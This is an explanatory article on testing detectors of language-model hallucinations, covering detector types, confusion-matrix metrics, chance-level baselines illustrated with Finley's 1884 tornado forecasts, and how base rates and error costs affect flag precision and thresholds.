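# Evaluating detectors of language model errors: validation across benchmarks, base rates and chance-level baselines

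## What is an error detector, and how is it tested?

An error detector labels or scores a language model's output for mistakes, such as an invented court case or a sentence in a summary that has no basis in the original document. The model that produced the output is called the generator. Generators write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so readers often cannot tell them apart. A working detector would let an operator withhold a doubtful answer or pass it to a person. Researchers test detectors on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of outputs, labeled to show which contain errors, and a rule for scoring detectors against those labels.

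### What counts as an error

Much of the literature uses the word "hallucination" for two different faults. An output can be false, or it can lack support in a source it should be based on, such as a document the user wants summarized. The faults often occur together, but neither implies the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the text supplied to the model gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998. That answer is true but contradicts the source, whereas 2001 would have been faithful to the source but false. A benchmark of factual accuracy and a benchmark of faithfulness would therefore give the same answer opposite labels.

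In the broad sense, a hallucination is any output that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead counts only output that is inconsistent with the user's input or the model's training data. It gives the example of a model whose training data end in September 2023. When asked for the latest Summer Olympics, the model names Tokyo, although the Paris games have since taken place. The answer is false because it is out of date, but it agrees with the training data, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination.

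*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) divides errors more finely, with a separate yes-or-no test for each of five types. One test covers contradicted facts, such as a claim that 19 countries use the euro when the number is 20. Another covers fabricated facts, such as the inclusion of a nonexistent "chromoflare device" in a list of the great inventions of the twentieth century. The other three cover conflicts with a supplied source, contradictions within a response, and violated instructions. A response without the error targeted by one test may still contain another type of error, so a benchmark's "correct" label often means only that the response lacks the targeted error.

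### The main kinds of detector

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to judge whether an output is correct. The prompt may include only the question and answer, or a source as well. Some recent judges return a verdict with a probability instead of written text, which makes them much cheaper to run.

Source checkers compare an answer with a document. Many use a model trained for natural language inference, the task of determining whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

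Other detectors sample several answers to the same question from the generator and measure how well they agree, on the assumption that guesses vary more than well-grounded answers. One common version of SelfCheckGPT measures how often the extra samples contradict the main answer. Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups.

Token-probability measures use the probabilities that the generator assigned to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer, and treat low probability as a sign of error.

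Probes are small classifiers trained on the generator's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Researchers usually fit them to answers that are already labeled.

Judges, source checkers and most agreement methods work from text alone, so they can also be used on a generator available only as an online service. Token-probability measures and probes need additional data from inside the generator or from its interface. The methods also differ in which errors they miss, as *DECK* (2026) describes. An agreement method misses a wrong answer that the generator repeats in every sample, and a token-probability measure misses one to which the generator assigns high probability. Both miss an error with both properties, but a judge can still catch it if its own information about the subject is accurate.

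### The steps of a test

In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using a common procedure that follows the usual order of steps.

1. **Collect outputs.** The generator answers every question in the dataset. Li and colleagues stored one main answer per question and five further samples for the methods that need them, so that all detectors worked on the same material.
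2. **Label them.** Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, compared each answer with reference answers and marked it as correct, as a hallucination or as an abstention. Li and colleagues then left out the abstentions. Other benchmarks rely on people: for RAGTruth, a collection of answers and summaries based on supplied sources, human annotators marked the passages that conflict with the source or lack support in it.
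3. **Score them.** The detector gives every answer a number, higher for answers more likely to be wrong. The labels stay hidden from it at this stage.
4. **Set a threshold.** The detector flags every answer whose score lies above it.
5. **Count.** The flags and the labels together yield the scores described below.

A label applies only to the text that was labelled, which constrains step 1. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, wanted to test token-probability measures on RAGTruth, which contains the generators' responses but not the token probabilities. New responses would have had no labels, so they ran the existing responses back through the same models to get the probabilities.

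The threshold deserves as much attention as the labels. Liu and colleagues flagged an item when the judge's probability of an error exceeded 0.5, a conventional threshold. Other researchers fit the threshold to labeled data, which inflates the results if they report them on the same items. Liu and colleagues measured this effect for combinations of judges, whose settings they had first chosen on the test items. When they instead chose the settings on four fifths of the data and tested on the remaining fifth, balanced accuracy (defined below) fell by at most 0.52 percentage points. A small loss is expected with few settings to choose from and well over a thousand items per error type, but results on a small benchmark are more prone to inflation.

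### Counting flags: 1,000 answers

Suppose a benchmark holds 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. The share of wrong answers, here 0.20, is the base rate, written π. A detector flags 160 of the wrong answers and 80 of the correct ones. Every answer falls into one of four cells:

| | Answer is wrong | Answer is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 (true positives, TP) | 80 (false positives, FP) | 240 |
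| Not flagged | 40 (false negatives, FN) | 720 (true negatives, TN) | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

All the common scores at a fixed threshold come from these four numbers:

| Score | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all answers that the detector classifies correctly | (160 + 720) / 1,000 | 0.88 |
| Recall | share of wrong answers that it flags | 160 / 200 | 0.80 |
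| False alarm rate | share of correct answers that it flags | 80 / 800 | 0.10 |
| Precision | share of flagged answers that are wrong | 160 / 240 | 0.67 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 160 / (2 × 160 + 80 + 40) | 0.73 |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of recall and specificity | (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 | 0.85 |

Specificity is one minus the false alarm rate, so it is 0.90 here. Recall is also called sensitivity or the true positive rate, and the false alarm rate is also called the false positive rate.

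People easily confuse the false alarm rate with the share of flags that are false, which is one minus precision. The detector in the example mistakenly flags 80 of the 800 correct answers, so its false alarm rate is one in ten. But it raises only 240 flags in total, so a third of its flags are wrong. Accuracy can also mislead, because a detector that never flagged anything would reach 0.80 on these data.

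F1 ignores the 720 true negatives, so its value depends on which class counts as positive. It is 0.73 with errors as the positive class, but the same flags give 2 × 720 / (2 × 720 + 40 + 80), or 0.92, if correct answers are positive instead. Some papers report the average of the two, macro-F1, which here is 0.83. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which class is positive.

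### Scoring a ranking: six answers

Two other widely used scores need no threshold. They measure how well a detector's scores put wrong answers ahead of correct ones. Take six answers, three of them wrong, in order of their scores:

| Answer | Detector's score | Label | Precision if flagging stops here | Recall if flagging stops here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | wrong | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| B | 0.8 | correct | 1/2 | 1/3 |
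| C | 0.7 | wrong | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| D | 0.4 | wrong | 3/4 | 3/3 |
| E | 0.3 | correct | 3/5 | 3/3 |
| F | 0.1 | correct | 3/6 | 3/3 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct item. With three wrong and three correct answers, there are nine pairs to compare. Answer A scores higher than all three correct answers, while C and D each score higher than E and F but lower than B. The wrong answer therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. Ties count as half. If C had scored 0.8, the same as B, the AUROC would have been 7.5/9, or 0.83. The curve plots recall against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves from high to low, and the area under it equals the share of pairs in which the error scores higher, with ties counted as half. A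 perfect ranking gives 1, and scores unrelated to the errors give 0.5 on average.

Average precision goes down the same list and takes the precision at each point where recall rises. scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, a function in a standard Python library for machine learning, computes it as

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

where Pₙ and Rₙ are precision and recall at the nth threshold. Recall rises by a third at A, at C and at D, so the sum is ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × ⅔ + ⅓ × ¾ = 0.81. The rows for B, E and F add nothing directly, though B lowers the precision at C and D. Average precision is a standard estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. Some software joins the points of that curve with straight lines instead, which can give too optimistic a value, so two programs may report slightly different figures for one ranking. AUROC and average precision also respond differently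 to the base rate, which affects the choice between them.

### Ranking well and deciding well

A good ranking does not guarantee good decisions. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector in the six-answer example flags A, B and C, which catches two of the three errors and raises one false alarm. A threshold of 0.35 would catch all three errors without adding a false alarm. Halving every score, so that A gets 0.45 and F gets 0.05, would not change the order, the AUROC or the average precision. But at a threshold of 0.5 the detector would no longer flag anything, and its recall would be zero.

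This happens with real detectors. *REALIS* (2026), a study of programs that try to tell AI-generated images from photographs, reports that the detector LASTED had an area under the curve of 0.81 but a recall of only 12 percent at the default threshold of 0.5, because nearly all images, real and generated, scored below the threshold. The detectors' rankings by F1 and by area under the curve had a rank correlation of only 0.35. The same arithmetic applies to text.

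Users with labeled data from the intended setting can often correct a badly placed threshold. A poor ranking is harder to fix, because no threshold can fully separate correct outputs from errors when their scores overlap. Researchers comparing methods therefore tend to prefer AUROC, while anyone deploying a detector also needs its recall and false alarm rate at the threshold in use.

Detectors with nearly the same balanced accuracy can make very different errors. On the RAGTruth test data, two of the judges that Liu and colleagues tried each had a balanced accuracy of about 82.7 percent. Pplx missed 31.5 percent of the hallucinated responses and wrongly flagged 3.2 percent of the others, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9 percent and wrongly flagged 28.8 percent. With 943 hallucinated and 1,732 clean responses, pplx made roughly 300 misses and 55 false alarms, and gpt-6-sol made about 55 misses and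 500 false alarms. Which judge is more suitable depends on whether misses or false alarms do more harm, so a hospital and a search engine would probably choose differently.

Calibration is distinct from both of these properties. A detector is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often errors occur, so that about 70 percent of the items it gives a 70 percent chance of error do contain one. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detectors on the output of small models. Self-evaluation, in which the generator rates its own answer, had the highest AUROC, a modest 0.688. Semantic entropy was the best calibrated, but only after Cherif corrected its scores, which had been higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

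### Detector, generator, benchmark

Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue in *Mycelium*, a review of hallucination benchmarks, that a score describes a detector together with a benchmark, not the detector alone. They count the threshold as part of the measurement, along with any conversion of the detector's output, such as merging flags on single sentences into one verdict on the whole answer. A detector's score can vary greatly between datasets even when the generator stays the same. In tests by Li and colleagues, a probe named SAPLMA reached an AUROC of 0.93 on tool-use tasks and 0.67 on summaries, with Llama-3.1-8B as the generator for both.

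A report should name the generator as well as the benchmark, because one benchmark may contain the output of several generators. On RAGTruth, the balanced accuracy of pplx was 85 percent for responses by Llama-2 models but 54 percent, barely above guessing, for responses by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The balanced accuracy of gpt-6-sol was 78 and 80 percent on the same two groups, so a change of generator can reverse the order of two judges. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) reports a similar reversal among four detectors on 200 trivia questions. Semantic entropy came last with one small generator (AUROC 0.69) and first with another (0.89). This evidence is much weaker, because the generators gave only 12 and 5 correct answers respectively, and the 95 percent interval around the 0.69 runs from 0.50 to 0.86.

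Agnimo and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 46 detection scores, four datasets and three generators, although the generators were small, older models. They measured agreement between the resulting rankings of the scores with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. When they kept the dataset and changed the generator, average tau was between 0.30 and 0.71, depending on the dataset. When they kept the generator and changed the dataset, it fell to between 0.09 and 0.13, so the ranking on one dataset was almost no guide to the ranking on another.

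## What score would a detector with no skill get?

In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of a tornado forecasting experiment. From March to May he had forecast whether conditions over the next 8 or 16 hours favored tornadoes in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 96.6 percent were correct. Two months later G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that a person who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2 percent of the time. The dispute that followed lasted almost a decade and produced several of the scores that researchers now use for error detectors. Murphy (1996) recounts it in *The Finley Affair*.

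Finley's counts fit the same four cells as a detector's flags:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Tornadoes occurred on only 1.8 percent of occasions, so nearly all of Finley's accuracy comes from 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. Gilbert called it a "serious fallacy" to treat the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult. Finley had real skill, even though always forecasting no tornado would have been more accurate. If he had scattered his 100 tornado forecasts at random, about 1.8 of them (100 × 51 / 2,803) would have come true, but 28 did.

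An accuracy of 96.6 percent is therefore hard to judge without knowing what a forecaster with no skill would have scored. The same is true of every score in the previous section, and for most of them we can calculate the no-skill score with simple algebra.

### Flagging at random

Take a detector that flags a share q of the items at random. Its flags have no connection with the labels, so on average it flags the same share of the wrong answers as of the correct ones. On a benchmark with N items and base rate π, the expected counts are

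TP = πqN, FP = (1 − π)qN, FN = π(1 − q)N, TN = (1 − π)(1 − q)N

and the scores follow from them:

| Score | Value for random flagging |
|---|---|
| Recall | q |
| False alarm rate | q |
| Precision | πq / (πq + (1 − π)q) = π |
| F1 | 2πq / (π + q) |
| Accuracy | πq + (1 − π)(1 − q) |
| Balanced accuracy | (q + 1 − q) / 2 = 0.5 |

van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *The Dutch Draw*, derive these values and a dozen more for yes-or-no classifiers in general. Their random detector flags a fixed number of items, which leaves the number of true positives as the only quantity that varies by luck, and the averages are then exact. A detector that tosses a coin separately for each item flags a slightly different number each time, which makes almost no difference except on very small benchmarks.

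A detector with no skill can reach any recall from 0 to 1 by changing how many answers it flags. Its precision stays at π, the share of answers that are wrong, however many it flags. On a benchmark where 80 percent of the answers are wrong, guessing therefore achieves a precision of 0.80.

A detector does better than chance when its precision exceeds the base rate. With base rate π, recall R and false alarm rate F, precision is πR / (πR + (1 − π)F), which exceeds π exactly when R exceeds F. Balanced accuracy exceeds 0.5 under the same condition. A reader who knows only the precision and the base rate can therefore tell whether the detector did better than chance, but not by how much.

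These formulas apply when each item has a single label. Benchmarks where detectors mark passages within an answer need a different calculation, which belongs in the discussion of answers, claims and words.

### Kappa, Matthews correlation and macro-F1

Two further scores have a chance value of zero by construction. Cohen's kappa (κ) compares a detector's accuracy A with A₀, the accuracy expected from random flagging at the same rate:

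κ = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀), where A₀ = πq + (1 − π)(1 − q)

Kappa is 1 for a perfect detector and negative for one that does worse than chance. In the 1,000-answer example, the base rate is 20 percent and the detector flagged 24 percent of the answers, so A₀ is 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.656. The detector's accuracy of 0.88 gives a kappa of 0.224 / 0.344, or 0.65.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between flags and labels when both are written as zeros and ones:

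MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Under random flagging, the two products in the numerator of MCC each have an expected size of about π(1 − π)q(1 − q)N², so they cancel and the expected MCC is about zero. In the 1,000-answer example, MCC is 112,000 / 170,833, or 0.66. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that kappa and MCC always have the same sign and that kappa is never farther from zero than MCC. The two are equal when a detector flags as many items as there are errors. Opitz finds kappa somewhat easier to interpret because the denominator of MCC depends more heavily on how often the detector flags.

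Kappa and MCC both go back to the argument over Finley. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed the square of MCC in 1885 and the formula for kappa in 1888, decades before either had its present name. Finley's forecasts have a kappa of 0.36 and an MCC of 0.38. The philosopher C. S. Peirce suggested recall minus the false alarm rate, which is 0.52 for the same data and equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. Peirce imagined a forecaster who is infallible on some share of occasions and guesses on the rest, and his score equals that share. Doolittle himself doubted the formula for kappa. He thought it worthless to average the success rates of two such different kinds of forecast, and thought that subtracting chance afterwards only made the worthlessness harder to see.

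Macro-F1, the average of F1 for errors and F1 for correct answers, has a less convenient chance value:

½ × [2πq / (π + q) + 2(1 − π)(1 − q) / (2 − π − q)]

This reaches 0.5 only when q equals π, and is lower for every other flagging rate. Opitz notes that some papers use the name macro-F1 for a different score, the harmonic mean of average precision over the two classes and average recall over them. That version is 0.5 for any random detector that flags some items but not all. The two versions can differ by as much as 0.5 on the same predictions. One team in a language-processing competition trained its system for one version and learned later that the organizers used the other. Of 42 competition reports that Opitz checked, fewer than a quarter gave a formula for their score.

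### Chance values at three base rates

The next table applies the formulas to four no-skill detectors. One tosses a fair coin for each item, one flags items at random at the base rate, and the other two are constant baselines.

| Base rate | Detector | Accuracy | F1 | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy | Kappa | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
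| 5% | Flag at base rate | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | Flag everything | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 | undefined |
| 5% | Flag nothing | 0.95 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0 | undefined |
| 50% | Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | Flag at base rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | Flag everything | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 | undefined |
| 50% | Flag nothing | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 | undefined |
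| 80% | Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | Flag at base rate | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | Flag everything | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0 | undefined |
| 80% | Flag nothing | 0.20 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0 | undefined |

An F1 of 0.85 would be remarkable at a base rate of 5 percent, where the best detector with no skill gets 0.10. At a base rate of 80 percent, it is lower than the score from flagging everything. Accuracy has the opposite weakness. When errors are rare, the no-skill detector with the highest accuracy is one that never flags anything, as Gilbert pointed out. A detector with no skill never gets a macro-F1 above 0.5 but can score far below it, so a macro-F1 of 0.45 might come from a poor detector or from a fairly good one that flags too much.

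Several of these cells depend on a convention. A detector that flags nothing has no precision, because there are no flags to divide by, so van de Bijl and colleagues treat its F1 as undefined. The table instead uses the formula 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which gives 0. For a constant detector, the numerator and denominator of MCC are both 0. Papers and programs often report this as 0, which is reasonable because a constant output carries no information.

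A more serious gap arises when a benchmark contains only errors or only correct items. Recall requires at least one error, the false alarm rate requires at least one correct item, and balanced accuracy, MCC and AUROC require both. *MMErroR* (2026), a test of models that reason about images and text, consists of 1,997 chains of reasoning, each containing one error. A model that always answered "error present" would be right every time, and its false alarm rate could not be measured. The benchmark gives credit only if the model also identifies the type of error, so that answer alone would earn no credit. *MMErroR* reports that the best of 12 models, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, classified the error correctly in 66.65 percent of cases. This figure does not measure how often the model would object to sound reasoning.

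### Chance values for rankings

A detector with no skill has an expected AUROC of 0.5 at every base rate. Random scores give 0.5 on average, while a detector that gives every item the same score gets exactly 0.5, because all pairs are ties. In HalluScan, Cherif compared the real detectors with both kinds of baseline, one that assigns random scores between 0 and 1 and one that gives every response the more common label. Despite its AUROC of 0.5, the second has an accuracy equal to the share of the larger class.

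Average precision has a chance value of about π, since random flagging has precision π at any depth of the list. With identical scores for all items it is exactly π. With random scores the expected value is slightly higher, because average precision looks only at the positions where an error stands, and that error counts toward the precision there. For P errors among N items in random order, the expected value is

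[H + (P − 1)(N − H) / (N − 1)] / N, where H = 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/N

With 200 errors among 1,000 answers, this is 0.205, close to the base rate of 0.2. For the six-answer list in the previous section, it is 0.645, even though only half the answers are wrong, so the 0.81 computed there is less impressive than it looks.

All of these are averages. A single random detector will score a little above or below them, and the best of many random detectors will usually score above them, which matters for the later discussion of scores near chance.

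### Choosing a baseline for F1

Because the chance value of F1 depends on q, any paper that compares F1 with "random" has to choose a flagging rate. Some papers use a fair coin (q = 0.5). Others flag at the base rate, which reduces the formula to 2π² / 2π = π. *MoVa* (2025), a study of models that classify moral values in text, does this, so a label that applies to 19.23 percent of the texts gets a baseline F1 of 0.1923. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), which tests probes for hallucinations, uses a stricter baseline called the Optimized Coin, which flags at random with the probability that gives the highest F1 on validation data.

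In expectation, a no-skill detector gets its highest F1 by flagging everything. Van de Bijl and colleagues show this by differentiating the formula for F1. If π is the base rate and q is the probability of flagging, the slope of 2πq / (π + q) with respect to q is 2π² / (π + q)², which is always positive. The highest chance value is therefore 2π / (1 + π), and an Optimized Coin should end up at or near it. This value exceeds the base-rate version by π(1 − π) / (1 + π). The gap is largest at a base rate of about 41 percent, where one "random" baseline is 0.41 and the other is 0.59.

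*Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), a study of models that look for distorted patterns of thought in text, derives a chance value for weighted F1, in which each class counts in proportion to its size. For a detector that guesses each class in proportion to its size, this value is the sum of the squared class shares. With two classes and a base rate of 80 percent, it is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68.

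Van de Bijl and colleagues want the highest no-skill value to serve as a minimum requirement. They think a model that scores below it on F1 should be seriously reconsidered, even if its developers optimized it for accuracy. In their example, a heart disease dataset in which 46 percent of patients are ill, flagging every patient yields an F1 of 0.63. Two standard methods, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbor classifier, scored lower. The requirement is reasonable if F1 measures what the user wants, because flagging everything would then serve the user better than a model that falls short. But it is too strict as a test of whether a detector has learned anything, as a well-known benchmark of language model errors shows.

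### ReaLMistake: skill below the baseline

*Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReaLMistake, a collection of 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. The models had to write math problems that met a list of requirements, check claims in detail against evidence, or decide whether a question could be answered. Fourteen faculty members and graduate students labeled the responses in about 90 hours. The tasks were meant to provoke mistakes, and about 62 percent of GPT-4's responses and about 80 percent of Llama 2's contained an error.

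Kamoi and colleagues then asked 12 language models whether each response contained an error, averaging the results over four differently worded prompts. They compared F1 with a random baseline that flags at the base rate and so has an F1 of π. They took the many detectors scoring below this baseline as a sign that the task is hard even for strong models. Of the 72 F1 scores, one for each detector on each of six combinations of task and generator, only 11 exceed the random baseline and only one exceeds the F1 of flagging everything.

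These numbers suggest that the detectors were nearly useless, but precision gives a different impression. It lies above the base rate in 50 of the 72 cases, in a few of them by a hair. The false alarm rate is missing from the published results, but it follows from precision P, recall R and the base rate:

F = R × π / (1 − π) × (1 − P) / P

When GPT-4-0125 checked GPT-4's math problems for errors, where π is 62.1 percent, its precision was 88.9 percent and its recall was 59.5 percent. The formula gives a false alarm rate of about 12 percent and a balanced accuracy of about 0.74. The table shows this case and three from the fact-checking task, all on GPT-4's responses. The last column is approximate because the published figures are averages over four prompts.

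| Detector and task | F1 | F1, flag at base rate | F1, flag everything | Precision | Recall | Implied balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0125, math problems | 70.9 | 62.1 | 76.6 | 88.9 | 59.5 | 0.74 |
| Llama 2 70B, fact checking | 69.9 | 62.9 | 77.2 | 62.4 | 83.2 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3 Opus, fact checking | 48.9 | 62.9 | 77.2 | 78.2 | 38.6 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4-0613, fact checking | 12.7 | 62.9 | 77.2 | 100.0 | 6.8 | 0.53 |

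On the math problems, GPT-4-0125 has a higher F1 than the random baseline but scores almost six points below flagging everything. It still clearly has skill, because it flagged about 58 of the 140 responses, and random flagging at that rate would give an F1 of about 50, some 20 points less than it achieved. Its kappa is about 0.43. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since the balanced accuracy of a random detector with 58 flags would typically differ from 0.5 by only about 0.04.

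Llama 2 70B had the highest F1 of all 12 detectors on the fact-checking task, seven points above the random baseline, because it flagged more than 80 percent of responses. Its precision was slightly below the base rate, so its flags didn't help identify which responses were wrong. GPT-4-0613 had the lowest F1 on the task and made no false alarms. But it flagged only about six responses per prompt, and six random flags would all land on errors about 6 percent of the time, so its perfect precision is weak evidence of skill. The comparison between Llama 2 and Claude 3 Opus is more reliable. Claude 3 Opus had an F1 21 points lower than Llama 2 but a better balanced accuracy.

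How often a model flags errors also depends on how the prompt is phrased. In experiments by Kamoi and colleagues, listing the "error" option first raised recall by 16 or 27 percent on average, depending on the rest of the wording, though the effect on the strongest models was small. Even a no-skill detector gets a higher F1 by flagging more, so changing the prompt can raise F1 without making the model better at telling right from wrong.

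This does not show that the detectors are good. GPT-4-0125 found only about 12 percent of the errors in GPT-4's responses on the other two tasks, while human experts, tested on 35 responses from each of the six sets, averaged an F1 of 95.7. The recall figures alone support the finding of Kamoi and colleagues that strong models missed most errors of some kinds. The comparison with random F1 adds little because it does not separate how well a detector distinguishes wrong responses from correct ones from how readily it flags responses.

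The models in ReaLMistake are also several generations old, and newer judges have beaten the higher baseline on other material. In the RAGTruth test by Liu and colleagues, 35 percent of the responses were hallucinated, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.52. The error rates published for pplx and gpt-6-sol imply F1 scores of about 0.79 and 0.76. Their balanced accuracies were almost identical, but their kappas were about 0.69 and 0.59. Two metrics can therefore rate the same detectors as no better than chance but differ in how far above chance they place a better one.

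### BenchMarker: the same pattern with newer models

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, tested language models on a neighboring task, finding flaws in multiple-choice questions. One of the flaws was contamination, meaning that the question already appears on the internet, where a model could have memorized it. The judge received search results and decided whether the question was among them, and people checked 229 questions by hand. Unusually, Balepur and colleagues printed the constant baselines and kappa next to every F1:

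| Method | Accuracy | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with Google search | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Always "flawed" | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Always "not flawed" | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |

The baselines agree with the formulas for a base rate of 54 percent. By F1 alone, GPT-5 does slightly worse than a program that labels every question contaminated. However, its precision was 0.86, which together with the F1 implies a recall of about 0.56, a false alarm rate of about 11 percent and a balanced accuracy of 0.73. This profile is close to that of GPT-4-0125 on the math problems. Balepur and colleagues traced the missed cases largely to the search service, which returned only part of what the public search engine finds. They kept the judge because of its accuracy and kappa, although its F1 alone would have given them reason to drop it.

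A second test in the same study has Finley's problem too. It used 4,123 existing labels, and the judges looked for violations of 19 rules of good question writing in university exams. Violations were rare, so always answering "not flawed" had an accuracy of 0.93. GPT-5 scored below that baseline, with an accuracy of 0.87 and a kappa of 0.30. Gemma-3 27B, a smaller open model, equaled the baseline but found almost none of the flaws, so its kappa was 0.02 and its F1 0.03. SAQUET, a tool that combines fixed rules with GPT-5, also had an accuracy of 0.93, but with a kappa of 0.48. Its developers had optimized it on these exams.

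## How does the base rate of errors change what a warning is worth?

Someone who reads a flagged answer wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. That probability is the detector's precision, and it depends on how common errors are as well as on how good the detector is. With base rate π, recall R and false alarm rate F, flagged wrong answers make up πR of a collection and flagged correct answers make up (1 − π)F, so Bayes' rule gives

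precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

A detector with a recall of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 0.1 would look strong on most benchmarks. The table shows its results on 1,000 answers at five base rates.

| Base rate | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Precision | Flags to read per error found | Random answers to read per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 1.1 | 2 |
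| 30% | 270 | 70 | 79% | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 2 | 10 |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% | 3.1 | 20 |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% | 12 | 100 |

The rule is simpler in odds. A flag multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by R / F, which is 9 here. At a base rate of 1 percent, a flag raises those odds from 1 to 99 to 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, so one in twelve flagged answers is wrong.

The last two columns matter to whoever reads the flagged answers. When 1 percent of answers are wrong, eleven flags in twelve are false, and a reviewer may stop reading them carefully. Yet the detector saves more work than it would at 50 percent, because finding an error without it would mean reading 100 answers instead of 12. When errors are rare, lowering the false alarm rate also improves precision far more than raising recall does. At 1 percent, perfect recall would raise precision only from 8 to 9 percent, while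 halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 15 percent.

The two judges from the RAGTruth test in the first section have the same balanced accuracy, but a lower base rate would widen the gap between them in flags read per error found. At that benchmark's base rate of 35 percent, a reviewer reads 1.1 flags per error found with pplx and 1.6 with gpt-6-sol. At a base rate of 1 percent, the numbers would be about 6 and 31, assuming that recall and the false alarm rate stay the same. The next section examines that assumption.

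### When flags are worth acting on

The psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen made the classic case for attention to base rates in 1955, in *Antecedent Probability and the Efficiency of Psychometric Signs, Patterns, or Cutting Scores*. In one of their examples, a questionnaire for screening army recruits flagged 55 percent of the men who adjusted poorly to service and 19 percent of those who adjusted well. If 5 percent of recruits adjust poorly, the questionnaire flags 275 of the 500 poor adjusters among 10,000 recruits and 1,805 of the other 9,500. About 87 percent of the men it flags would have adjusted well. Its accuracy is 80 percent, while accepting everyone would be right 95 percent of the time.

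Meehl and Rosen derived a condition for when a test improves on the base rate. Acting on the flags gives more correct decisions than never flagging only if πR exceeds (1 − π)F, or equivalently if

π / (1 − π) > F / R

A detector is more accurate than a constant forecast of "no error" only if its correct warnings outnumber its false ones, which also means its precision is above one half. The detector in the table meets this condition only at base rates above 10 percent. Finley's tornado forecasts did not meet it. They included 28 correct warnings and 72 false ones, so Gilbert's constant forecast of "no tornado" was more accurate.

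Accuracy counts a missed tornado and a needless warning as equally bad, and few users would agree. Let M be the cost of a miss and C the cost of a false alarm. Acting on the flags now pays if πRM exceeds (1 − π)FC, which means that precision must exceed C / (C + M). The same reasoning sets the threshold for a single answer. If the answer has a probability p of being wrong, leaving it alone costs pM on average and flagging it costs (1 − p)C, so the operator should flag it when

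p > C / (C + M)

The conventional threshold of 0.5 is right only when a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the operator should flag every output with a probability of error above 0.05.

This p must be the probability in the setting where the detector is used. Suppose a judge is well calibrated on a benchmark where half the answers are wrong, and it gives an answer an 80 percent chance of error, or odds of 4 to 1. In a setting where 5 percent of answers are wrong, the starting odds are 1 to 19 rather than even, so the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 19, or a chance of about 17 percent. An operator who keeps the judge's original scale has to move the threshold instead. A threshold of 5 percent in this setting corresponds to 50 percent on the original scale.

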